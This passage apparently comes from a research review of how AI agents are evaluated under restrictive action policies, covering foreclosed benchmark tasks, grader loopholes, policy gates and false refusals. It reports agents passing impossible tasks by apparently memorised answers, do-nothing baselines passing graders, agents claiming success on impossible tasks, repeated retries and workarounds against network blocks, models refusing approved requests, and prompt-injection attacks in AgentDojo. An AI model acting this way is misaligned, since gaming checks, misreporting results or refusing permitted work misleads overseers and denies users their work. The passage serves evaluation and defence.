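A compliant reference solution proves that a task can be passed under the policy, but not that an agent could find a way to do so within its time limit. For configure-git-webserver, the original solution installs system packages, creates a user account and runs a login service as administrator, none of which the strictest policy allows. Davidovich and colleagues instead wrote their own login service, which admits the expected user even though the machine has no such account. The agents passed 19.4% of their restricted runs on this task and 58.3% of their unrestricted ones. The policy turned a routine set-up job into a small engineering project, so it would be unfair to blame the agents for the whole difference.

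Some of the 32 new solutions also rely on knowledge that an agent lacks. One uses a password to decrypt the benchmark's own answer. In two DNA-design tasks, the new solutions cut the sequences at positions taken from the original answer, without running any design software. These solutions show that the policy permits the finished files, but not that it permits the work needed to produce them. An earlier solution to a document-processing task passed without reading the scanned documents, and Davidovich and colleagues replaced it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a stricter test, in which the evaluators solve every case by the method the instructions prescribe and record whether the result reaches the pass mark. By that standard, fewer than 82 tasks might count as possible.

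The foreclosed label can be wrong too, because failing to write a solution may only mean that nobody thought of the right one. The evidence is stronger for six of the seven tasks, whose instructions name a place where the policy forbids writing. The evidence for count-dataset-tokens is weaker because it depends on a search for another copy of the file, and a single overlooked copy on any permitted domain would make the label wrong. Davidovich and colleagues did find copies elsewhere for two other tasks that normally use files from Hugging Face.

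No run should pass a foreclosed task, so any pass is a useful warning. Under the strictest policy, 13 runs passed count-dataset-tokens by submitting exactly the right number. Davidovich and colleagues describe a run in which the network blocked the download and the agent never counted anything. The model may have memorised the answer from its training data, but there isn't enough evidence in the record to tell. The grader checks only that the number appears in the answer file. A repair rule that can only widen what a grader accepts can't fix this fault.

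The success rates imply 18 passes on the seven tasks, five of them by Grok 4.5. That agent attempted count-dataset-tokens only three times under this policy, so at least two of its passes came on tasks that require writing to a protected place. Either the graders passed work that the agent had not done, or at least one of these tasks is possible. The five passes affect the ranking. Grok 4.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 200 passes to 198 on all 89 tasks, but they tie at 195 on the 82 possible tasks.

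### Whether foreclosed tasks belong in the score

Davidovich and colleagues keep all 89 tasks in their headline results and report the 82 separately. An organisation that adopts the policy loses the foreclosed work, so a score that leaves it out understates the loss. If foreclosed tasks were removed, a policy that foreclosed 80 of the 89 could show no loss, because only the other nine would count. Each policy would also be scored on its own set of tasks, so a team could no longer compare two policies directly. The people who decide which tasks to remove may also want the policy to look good.

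A foreclosed task is useless for judging an agent's skill, because even a skilled agent should fail it, and a pass suggests a guess or a faulty grader. Keeping such tasks also understates the differences between agents. Claude Sonnet 5 loses 2.6 times as many points as Grok 4.5 on the full set, but 5.6 times as many on the possible tasks. An agent trained to raise its full score could gain points on foreclosed tasks only through tricks such as submitting a memorised answer.

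The full score is not a very good measure of what the organisation loses, either. A manager who makes system directories read-only would normally have new programs installed elsewhere. Changing a few words in the instructions would then make build-pov-ray possible again. Its failure under the policy reflects the task writer's habits more than any work the organisation has given up.

A team that wants to know whether its agent has a problem should therefore remove the tasks that are no longer possible from both conditions. Removing them only from the restricted runs in Boundary-Bench would make the average loss 9.8 points instead of 8.6, because the easy foreclosed tasks would still raise the unrestricted score. A team deciding whether to adopt the policy should keep the foreclosed tasks in and list each one with the restriction that blocks it. A manager can then decide whether to reword each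 task, grant an exception or give up the work.

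## When stopping is the right result

When a customer asks for a change that the new rules forbid, the airline agent should decline, explain the rule and leave the booking alone. A completion score counts this as a success only if the grader can tell a correct stop from a failure.

### Requests that should end in a stop

An agent should stop for good if the policy forbids the request, or if it needs a person's approval and the person says no. Other stops are temporary. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe three situations in which an agent should pause:

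- **Missing information.** A manager asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, and the company employs two Sarahs. The agent should ask which one.
- **Missing approval.** A $5,000 bonus needs explicit authorisation, which nobody has given. The agent should state exactly what it is about to do and wait.
- **An unconfirmed result.** The agent has restarted a server and can't tell whether it is running again. It should check, and hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear.

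Whether an agent should continue after a pause depends on the reply. The same bonus request should end in a payment if the approver agrees and in a stop if the approver declines. A benchmark whose simulated user always agrees, as in ST-WebAgentBench, can't distinguish an agent that waits for the answer from one that asks and then ignores it.

### Correct stops that score zero

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks through one shared test system. They point out that web-agent benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. They left the graders unchanged and had a language model search the run records for behaviour that the scores don't show, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. With graders like these, a new rule could turn many harmful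 failures into harmless stops without changing the completion rate.

An agent that stops can also be marked wrong because of how it formats its response. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the software that ran the agents gave different instructions. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. The benchmark also tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed.

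Some graders even record a stop as harm. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. When Yu and colleagues tested their gate on its Slack tasks with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the benchmark reported a successful attack in 11 of 105 runs. In all 11, the gate had refused every call the attacker wanted, but the grader for that attack counts an attempt as a success even if it was blocked.

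### Inaction that passes

The opposite fault is to reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a baseline agent that ended each run immediately, without taking any action, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. The grader checks the final database and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. If the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and the task requires no text, an agent that does nothing passes. In one such task, the user asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse. A second baseline, which printed all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the required text on some tasks is as short as "4".

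The benchmark's maintainers have not closed this loophole for the airline domain. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), they corrected some airline tasks in the March 2026 release of τ²-bench but kept the same two checks. They added another check to most retail tasks, in which a language model judges written statements about the run, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline scoring unchanged and also records a verdict on policy compliance, which does not affect the score.

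### When nobody can approve

AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction, with no user available to answer questions. Yu and colleagues wrote a security policy for its banking tasks, and their first version required a separate confirmation before any change. Nobody could give that confirmation, so the rule made the agent fail legitimate tasks. They replaced it with a rule that the account holder's own messages must ask for the change. They revised the rule after looking only at runs without attacks, and they acknowledge that the banking completion rates are therefore not an independent test.

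The problem remained in two of the 48 attack-free runs, where the gate refused to pay a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Under the revised policy, the agent should show such a number to the account holder instead of paying. At a real bank this might delay the payment by a few minutes, but in the benchmark it counts as a failure.

A team that rewrites a rule so that a benchmark can run may end up testing a weaker rule than the organisation wants. Two better options are to add a simulated approver, which should sometimes refuse, or to accept a properly worded request for approval as the correct ending.

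### Scoring stops separately

Before scoring stops, the team labels each task with how it should end. The team has to update both these labels and the answer key whenever the policy changes.

| Right ending | The agent acts | The agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the request | Completion, if the work is correct | Needless stop |
| Stop | Wrongful continuation | Correct stop |

The team can then report three rates instead of folding everything into one score:

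- **Correct stops:** the share of runs on stop tasks in which the agent leaves the forbidden action undone and explains why or hands over to a person.
- **Wrongful continuations:** the share of runs on stop tasks in which the forbidden action is actually carried out. Attempts that a gate refused don't count.
- **Needless stops:** the share of runs on tasks to finish in which the agent gives up although a permitted route was open.

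*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies a simple version of this scheme to 2,160 runs on τ²-bench. For each run, a short program checks whether the answer key contains any change to the database and whether the agent made one. The four possible results are a correct action, a missed action, a premature commitment (a change where the key has none) and a correct refusal.

The program was better at catching forbidden changes than a language model that judged the conversations. In a sample of 120 runs, human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The program flagged all 11, while the judge missed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, even when given the policy. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking may be polite and helpful throughout, so the transcript looks fine. A stronger judge missed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most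 of the correct runs.

Im's label "correct refusal" means only that nothing changed, so an agent that crashed at the first step would get it on every stop task. The same agent would also miss every required action, so the rates are informative only when read together. Deciding which ending is right can also be difficult. Im's two annotators, working independently, agreed in only 75% of runs on whether the agent had been right to make or withhold a change. A team should settle such disagreements before it sees any results.

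### Testing the claims about compliance bias

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that benchmarks and product metrics reward agents for going ahead when they lack the information or authority to do so. They call this incentive "compliance bias" and propose three measures to expose it. The Safety Rate is the share of hazardous requests on which the agent stops or gives a warning. The Usability Rate is the share of safe requests that it carries out without unnecessary friction. The Informed Refusal Rate is the share of its stops on hazardous requests in which it names the specific thing missing. This last measure fills the gap in Im's labels, because an agent that crashes doesn't name what is missing.

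The study tested seven models on 144 simulated requests in personnel management and server administration. Of these, 120 were hazardous, and in the other 24 the user had already given the necessary approval. Each model ran in three setups: with a minimal prompt, with cautionary rules in the prompt, and with a checkpoint, which is a gate that checks for missing fields, missing approval and unconfirmed results. The table shows the Safety Rate followed by the Usability Rate for four of the models.

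| Model | Minimal prompt | Rules in prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

The table shows why reporting both rates is useful. The rules in the prompt raised GPT-4o's Safety Rate by 30 points, but the model then carried out only one of the 24 approved requests, which the Safety Rate alone would not show.

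The paper's broader claims are less well supported. It calls compliance bias universal because every model went ahead with some hazardous requests under the minimal prompt. But that prompt included instructions to proceed efficiently and not to delay, so the result shows how the models behave when told to hurry. The paper also calls Claude Opus 4.6's refusal of most approved requests a second form of compliance bias, though refusing is the opposite of a bias towards going ahead.

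Benchmarks don't always reward action. The paper cites the do-nothing agent's 38% as part of its case, but in that example the benchmark rewarded inaction. Whether a benchmark favors acting or stopping depends on how many of its tasks should end in a stop and how it scores them.

The checkpoint's effect on usability is uncertain because the prompt changed as well. In the checkpoint condition, the prompt contained an extra instruction to go ahead without asking again once the user had approved, which is exactly what the 24 safe requests test. GPT-4o's rise from one completed request to 22 may therefore come from the instruction rather than the checkpoint. A run with the instruction but no checkpoint would have shown which. The 24 safe requests are also a smaller sample than their number suggests, probably drawn from only four originals, because the full set of 144 consists of 24 originals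 and five paraphrases of each.

The Safety Rate never rose above 91%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the shortfall to runs in which the agent declined on its own and never reached the checkpoint. If they are right, no hazardous action took place in those runs, and the measure counted correct stops as safety failures.

### Two gates that raised the score

On a benchmark with many tasks where the agent should stop, stricter enforcement can raise completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested four hand-written gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, running each task five times. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked an action, where completion rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

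Yu and colleagues also found gains on the airline tasks when they ran their gate with Gemma, the model from their retail test, and with Llama-3.3-70B.

| 250 airline runs per condition | Passes without gate | Passes with gate | Database changes without gate | Database changes with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 98 (39.2%) | 119 (47.6%) | 353 | 116 |
| Llama | 57 (22.8%) | 117 (46.8%) | 413 | 28 |

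Llama gained 24 points (95% interval 13 to 36). Gemma gained 8.4 points, which could be chance because the interval (−1.2 to +18.0) includes zero, although the improvement is clearer when two, three or four runs of a task must all succeed.

Both papers credit the gates with blocking forbidden changes that would have made the final state wrong. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates from *Reason Less, Verify More* passed all 16 runs, while agents without them passed at most one of 16.

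In Im's tests without any gates, two OpenAI models changed the database in 58 of 300 airline runs when the answer key contained no change, but in only two of 240 retail runs. A gate can prevent such changes only if it has the right facts. Im's gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the runs that Im traced, the gates relied on a summary that left out details such as the order status and whether the customer had been authenticated.

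Yu and colleagues add that blocking a violation lets the agent plan again and recover. Recovery seems to have played a limited part in the Llama results. The gated agent passed 117 runs but made only 28 database changes, two of which broke a rule. No passing run contained a violation, so at most 26 passing runs included a change, and the agent changed nothing in at least 91. Without the gate it passed only 57 runs, so at least 34 of the 60 additional passes came from runs in which it changed nothing.

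A run that changes nothing can pass only if the task's correct outcome is no change. Each task ran five times, so the 91 such passes must come from at least 19 of the 50 tasks. This agrees with the original τ-bench, where the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the 50 airline tasks, which is also 19.

For Llama, then, the gate helped largely by stopping the agent from changing the database when it should have left it alone. That is consistent with the spoiled-state explanation, but it is little evidence of how well the agent can finish permitted work. If exactly 19 tasks should leave the database unchanged, the gated agent passed at most 26 of the 155 runs that required a change, or 17%, compared with 46.8% of all runs.

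The same arithmetic is inconclusive for Gemma, because its 116 changes could account for nearly all of its passes. The evidence in *Reason Less, Verify More* points towards prevention. The gate against ineligible cancellations was the only one whose removal lowered the score, and none of the 161 calls that gate refused were in the answer key.

Neither paper found a gain on retail tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* attributes this to the retail tools, which already reject many forbidden changes. The do-nothing agent scored 6.0% on retail, so another reason may be that few retail tasks can be passed by changing nothing.

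### What a do-nothing agent would settle

Neither paper reports a score for an agent that does nothing. Running such an agent on the same release of the benchmark would take almost no compute and would show which tasks pass without any work. If it passed 19 of the 50 tasks, it would score 38%, higher than both GPT-4o mini and Llama without gates. With gates, GPT-4o mini would be only four points ahead of it and Llama about nine. The true figure may be lower, because some tasks that expect no change may still require the agent to tell the customer something.

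Comparing completion on the tasks that the do-nothing agent fails would be more useful, since an agent can't pass those by doing nothing. If completion on those tasks also rises with the gate in place, the agent is recovering and doing permitted work that it previously spoiled. If completion falls, the gate has raised the overall score while reducing useful work.

The baseline can't show whether the gated agent stopped well. About 66% of the refusals in the Llama runs enforced the rule that the customer must first confirm the change. On a task that expects no change, the run may pass whether the agent explained the policy after a refusal or kept retrying until the conversation ended. To tell these apart, the team has to check what the agent told the customer.

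## Permitted actions that are wrongly refused

The airline agent can fail a task without doing anything wrong, for example if a customer agrees to a permitted flight change and the gate refuses it. To find such false refusals, the team needs to know what the gate refused and whether the written policy permitted it.

### The gate as a classifier

A gate works as a classifier of actions, and it can make mistakes in both directions.

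| | Gate allows | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy permits the action | Correct pass | False refusal |
| Policy forbids the action | Admitted violation | Correct refusal |

Three rates describe how well it does this:

- **false-refusal rate** = permitted actions refused ÷ all permitted actions proposed
- **admitted-violation rate** = forbidden actions allowed ÷ all forbidden actions proposed
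- **refusal precision** = forbidden actions refused ÷ all actions refused

Suppose the airline agent proposes 900 permitted actions and 100 forbidden ones, and the gate refuses 45 of the permitted actions and 80 of the forbidden ones. The gate's false-refusal rate is 5%, its admitted-violation rate is 20%, and its refusal precision is 64% (80 of 125).

Precision depends on the agent as well as the gate. If the team switches to an agent that proposes only 10 forbidden actions in 1,000, the same gate will refuse about 8 of those and about 50 permitted ones. Its precision will drop to about 14%, even though the gate is no worse.

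A low false-refusal rate can still affect many tasks, because each run contains many actions. At 5% per action, a run with 15 permitted actions has a 54% chance of at least one false refusal if errors are independent. *AgentPolicyForge* reports a similar effect with a language model trained to act as a gate. On a set of recorded runs averaging about 15 calls each, the model blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 runs that followed the policy.

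A gate can't be judged by its number of refusals alone. *POLAR* (2026), which tests a gate for customer-service agents, counts 1,745 refusals in runs by six agents. The largest share, 38%, came from retail, which the paper attributes to over-blocking of returns and exchanges. But the counts don't separate right refusals from wrong ones, so they can't give a false-refusal rate.

High precision isn't enough either. *CURA* (2026) describes a check that decides whether a task is possible before an agent starts work on a computer. The check rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones, so its precision was 100%. But it missed the other seven impossible tasks, and the agent claimed success on all of them.

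### A stricter gate or a better one

A team can let through fewer violations by making its gate stricter or by making it better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones. The table extends the airline example.

| Gate | Forbidden actions allowed (of 100) | Permitted actions refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 45 |
| Same gate, stricter threshold | 8 | 135 |
| Better gate | 8 | 27 |

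Both changes cut admitted violations from 20 to 8. The stricter threshold triples false refusals, while the better gate reduces them. A team that tracks only violations can't tell the two changes apart, and might be surprised when completion falls after one and not the other.

Kaptein and colleagues treat strictness as a tolerated risk of violation. In their framework, each rule gives a proposed action a probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break that rule. The gate combines these into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

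**score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …**

The organisation sets a risk budget, the expected number of violating tasks it will tolerate, and the gate must intervene often enough to stay within it. With a smaller budget, the gate must also refuse actions with lower scores, and more of those would have been harmless.

The formula also means that adding rules can make a gate stricter even if nobody changes the threshold. If one rule gives an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the score is 5%. If ten rules each give it 5%, the score is 40%. That is correct if the ten risks are independent, but much too high if all ten rules respond to the same feature of the action.

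A rule can also score the wrong thing. One of the paper's example rules scores outgoing messages by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed during the task, whatever the message contains. After reading a confidential file, an agent would get the same score for emailing a lunch order as for emailing the file.

*AgentPolicyForge* compares guards on both kinds of error. A guard is a gate that uses a language model to judge each proposed call. Every guard judged the same recorded calls, from 535 episodes that violated a policy and 535 that complied. The table shows the share of violating episodes in which a forbidden call got through and the share of compliant episodes in which the guard blocked something.

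| Guard | Violations let through | Compliant episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the better guard on this test than GPT-6-luna and Phi-4, since it did better on both measures. PolicyGuard-4B blocked less compliant work than Haiku but let through three times as many violations, so the choice between them depends on which error is more harmful.

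After training, Qwen3-14B, an open model, let fewer violations through but blocked more compliant work. The paper changes the threshold to test whether training only made the guard stricter. The guard grades each call from 0 to 4, and normally only a 4 blocks it. If every grade of 2 or above blocks the call, the untrained guard lets through 3.2% of violations and blocks 14.6% of compliant episodes. The trained guard lets through 3.0% and blocks 12.5%, which is slightly better on both measures and suggests that training did more than make it stricter.

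The results at the normal threshold also suggest that training improved the guard as well as making it stricter. If a team applied the stricter threshold to a random 36% of episodes and the normal threshold to the rest, the untrained guard would block about as much compliant work as the trained guard does at the normal threshold, but it would let through about 13.8% of violations instead of 8.2%.

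A more elaborate version of the training also appeared to improve the guard. It let through 8.2% of violations, compared with 10.8% for a simpler version, though it blocked slightly more compliant work. The advantage disappeared at the stricter threshold. The simpler guard had already flagged 13 of the 15 extra violations that the more elaborate one caught, but had graded them too low to block, so most of the gain amounted to a change of threshold.

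These figures probably understate how often a guard errs in practice, because the test contains only cases that both a program and a human reviewer could settle. It would have left out most disputes such as whether one "yes" covers two changes. The test measures only blocking decisions, so it can't show how many tasks the agent would have completed.

### How rules go wrong

Many gates have no threshold to adjust, so their false refusals come from the rules themselves. Kaptein and colleagues give eight example rules, six of which return only 0 or 1, and the gate that Yu and colleagues built works the same way.

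Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into candidate rules, and found that many would have blocked legitimate work. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. One candidate rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Exempting those two tools fixed the problem.

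Among the airline tools, the model applied the customer confirmation requirement to eight that only read or calculate, so an agent would have needed the customer's confirmation to check a flight's status. Other rules depended on information that the blocked tool doesn't receive, or on tools that don't exist. A larger commercial model made a similar mistake. It produced an authentication rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools, because the airline system has no way to authenticate anyone.

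Simple checks compare each rule with the list of tools. They repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. When the researchers switched off all the checks and compiled another set of candidates, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. The checks examine one rule at a time, so they would miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

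Errors of this kind are easy to notice once the gate is running, because completion collapses. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe subtler ones. Their system, developed mainly at Google, writes a new policy for each task. To keep untrusted material from influencing the rules, the model that writes the policy sees the user's request and the tools' documentation, but not the data the agent will work with. It has to guess what those data look like, and some tasks fail because it guesses wrong:

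- A rule expects "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database has "London Luxury".
- A check rejects a change to the user's rent "standing order" because the bank's records list it as a one-time payment.
- The policy leaves out a tool that the agent needs for reading information.

The gate built by Yu and colleagues was equally literal. It decided whether the user had asked for a change by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay", so on a travel task it refused a calendar entry that the user had requested with the words "add an event".

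In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, agents completed slightly fewer tasks overall with a policy than without one. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the difference was one to five tasks, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses realistic office and web software, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with a policy and 45 without. The agents also saw the policy in their prompts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the refusals.

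How much a refusal lowers task completion depends on whether the agent has another way to do the work. On the full set of 108 Toolathlon tasks, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed. Most of the AgentDojo refusals fell on the step that makes the requested change, such as setting a new payment amount. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since the paper doesn't label them as right or wrong.

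More detailed rules can reduce wrongful refusals. Tiffany and colleagues compared their policies with a plain list of permitted tools for each task. In one case, a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The plain list left out the tool for sending email because the user hadn't mentioned sending any, and the task failed when an item required a reply. The detailed policy allowed a reply, but only to the person who had sent the list. On Toolathlon, the detailed policies ruled out about twice as many attacks as the plain lists, and agents completed at least as many tasks under them with every model.

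### Replaying the rules over recorded runs

A team can look for bad rules before it switches the gate on. It checks each call in recordings of the agent working without a gate, and counts how many calls the rules would have refused in runs that passed. Yu and colleagues did this for each pairing of a rule with a tool. Their gate makes decisions without a language model, so the replay takes almost no compute.

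The replay exposed a serious error in a set of rules for telephone customer service. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in passing runs. About half of all passing runs included such a request, so the live gate would have put many of them at risk of failing.

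The rule had passed all the earlier checks because the tools it named existed and it did not block anything it depended on. The same condition applied to the tool for resuming a suspended line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Removing the whole rule would have lost a useful restriction, so only its link to payment requests needed fixing.

Yu and colleagues flag a pairing if it refuses at least 90% of the calls in passing runs. They developed the method because of the telephone error, so it has not yet caught an error they did not already know about. It flagged nothing on the airline and retail tasks, although the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 airline bookings. A 90% threshold will catch a rule whose meaning is reversed, but it would miss a rule that refuses a third of permitted calls.

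A refusal inside a passing run may be correct, because a run can break a rule and still pass, as the retail results showed. The recorded conversation also continues unchanged after each refusal, whereas a live agent could ask the customer again. Most of the airline and retail refusals came from the requirement for a fresh "yes" before each change, which an agent can usually satisfy by asking.

### Judging individual refusals

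Measuring refusal precision requires comparing the refused calls with the policy. Yu and colleagues first checked whether their hand-written reference rules, which had set the violation flag, would have refused the same calls. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full policy and conversation and asked it to judge the refusals in passing runs.

| Judge | Airline refusals upheld | Retail refusals upheld |
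|---|---|---|
| Reference rules, all refusals in the replay | 228 of 228 (100%) | 153 of 159 (96%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, refusals inside passing runs | 22 of 43 (51%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |

The samples differ, but the disagreement is still large. The model classified 57 of the 109 refused calls as permitted. In 48 of those cases, it had counted one "yes" as approval for several changes, the same difference of interpretation that affected the retail results. It was wrong about six others, where the transcripts showed that the agent had not authenticated the customer. The remaining three calls were wrongly refused.

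All three false refusals came from a rule based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The airline's policy still lets these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocked every use of the tool that handles both flight changes and cabin upgrades. Yu and colleagues found a fourth false refusal of the same kind, which the model had upheld because it misread the sentence the same way.

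The reference rules could not have revealed any of these errors because one of those rules contained the same mistake. Their perfect agreement with the gate on airline calls showed only that the two sets of rules matched. The mistake also led the reference rules to count 10 permitted cabin changes as violations. To catch such errors, a team needs a judge who works from the policy itself, and it has to check that judge's decisions too.

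If the model's other decisions to uphold a refusal were correct, four of the 109 refusals were false under the strict reading of the confirmation rule, and refusal precision was 96%. Under the lenient reading, 52 were false and precision was about 52%.

### The cost on ordinary tasks

False refusals matter most when they stop ordinary work. To measure this effect, Yu and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks without attacks, three times under each condition, using the model from their retail test. The agent completed 79.2% of runs without a defence, 70.8% with the gate and 58.3% with tool filtering. Tool filtering is a simpler defence that chooses a set of tools for each task and removes the rest, which sometimes included tools the agent needed.

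With the gate, task completion fell by 8.3 points, or four of 48 runs. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so the true effect could be zero. The gate refused a call in only three attack-free runs. Two of these were the bill payments described earlier, where the account number appeared only in the bill. In the third, the agent was about to send a refund to the user's own account by mistake, so the refusal prevented an error. At least one of the four lost passes must therefore have come from a run in which the gate refused nothing, and the gate can't have caused that loss. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the measured drop was only 2.1 points.

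The cost was much larger in some of the benchmark's other suites.

| Suite | No gate | Gate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to where the agent learns whom to contact or what to open. The main rules allow an action only if the user named its target, such as a person, channel or web link. This works fairly well in banking, where users usually name the person they want to pay or have paid that person before. On Slack, a workplace messaging service, a user might ask for a summary of an article Bob posted. The agent has to open a link the user never mentioned, and the gate can't distinguish it from a link an attacker has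 planted.

A repair to the rules accounts for more than half of the Slack loss. The compiler had attached a condition about recipients to tools that have no recipient field, such as the one for posting to a channel, so the condition never applied. An automatic check replaced it with a broader condition covering any kind of target. This repair acted much like a stricter threshold. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 runs to none, but the agent's completion rate on attack-free tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

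On Workspace, a suite of email, calendar and file tasks, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks with or without the unrepaired rules. But five of the six links between rules and tools could never take effect, and attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a gate. If a new gate doesn't change the completion rate, the team should check that its rules work.

Some of the Slack refusals may have been correct under the policy. Yu and colleagues wrote that policy themselves, and if it restricts the agent to targets the user named, it rules out tasks such as summarising Bob's article. They also acknowledge that the repaired rules are broader than the sentences they came from, so other refusals may be false. They audited individual refusals only for airline and retail calls, so the 76 points cannot be divided between the two causes. Reducing false refusals would require narrower rules. To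 allow the tasks the policy rules out, the organisation would have to change the policy, perhaps by letting the user approve a link the agent finds.

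## Permitted work the agent fails to finish

Sometimes a refusal is correct and another route to the goal is open, but the agent still doesn't finish. Boundary-Bench isolates this case fairly well. Its 82 possible tasks each have a permitted solution, and Davidovich and colleagues confirmed before every run that permitted operations still worked, so false refusals should be rare.

### From a refusal to a failed run

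The statistics task in R shows the usual sequence. CRAN, the main archive for R packages, is not on the list of permitted domains, and in 31 of the 36 restricted runs its main servers returned a bare "forbidden" error. The agents tried other mirrors until they found the package they needed in a permitted operating-system repository. They then installed it privately, which is why the runs failed.

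A run can go wrong at any of these steps. The agent may keep retrying the blocked action, run out of time on the detour, deliver a wrong or incomplete result, or give up.

Retries are common when the network limit blocks an action. Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete logs hit at least one limit. Those that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals, and one run had 171. About 62% of network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination that had already been blocked. Some of these repeats came from package installers, which retry by default, rather than from the agent. Errors that look final, such as a read-only folder error, led to no repeat attempts.

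### More timeouts and wrong answers

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs on the 82 possible tasks by when they ended. They counted a run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task, and as a wrong solution otherwise.

| Policy (2,952 runs each) | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
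| None | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

After the audit of tasks and graders, 218 lost passes remained, which equals the 7.4-point fall in success. Timeouts account for about 59% of the added failures and wrong solutions for about 37%.

The early-stop category is too narrow to establish Davidovich and colleagues' conclusion that agents don't give up more often under the policy. If an agent spends half an hour on blocked mirrors and then reports that the download is impossible, it has given up, but its run counts as a wrong solution.

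The R task also affects the split. It lost 32 passes, and if none of those runs timed out, they account for about 40% of the roughly 80 extra wrong solutions. Anyone who thinks the task's grader was too strict has reason to discount that increase heavily.

Most of the drop in success comes from the 32 tasks for which Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still works, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A team can therefore predict where a new policy will lower success by replaying its reference solutions under that policy before running any agent.

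Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while almost all the extra failures from OpenAI's models in the Codex harness were wrong solutions. The open-weight models all ran in a different harness, Terminus-2, so the harness could explain the difference.

### How a time limit turns cost into failure

To measure cost more precisely, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on two tasks. In caffe-cifar-10, which uses the deep-learning library Caffe and a standard set of labelled images, the policy cut the pass rate from 90% to 29% and tripled the median cost of a run. In compile-compcert, which involves building a compiler, the median cost rose by a factor of 2.9, but the pass rate stayed at about 84%.

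The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. If the average cost on the Caffe task rose as much as the median did, each success cost about nine times as much as before.

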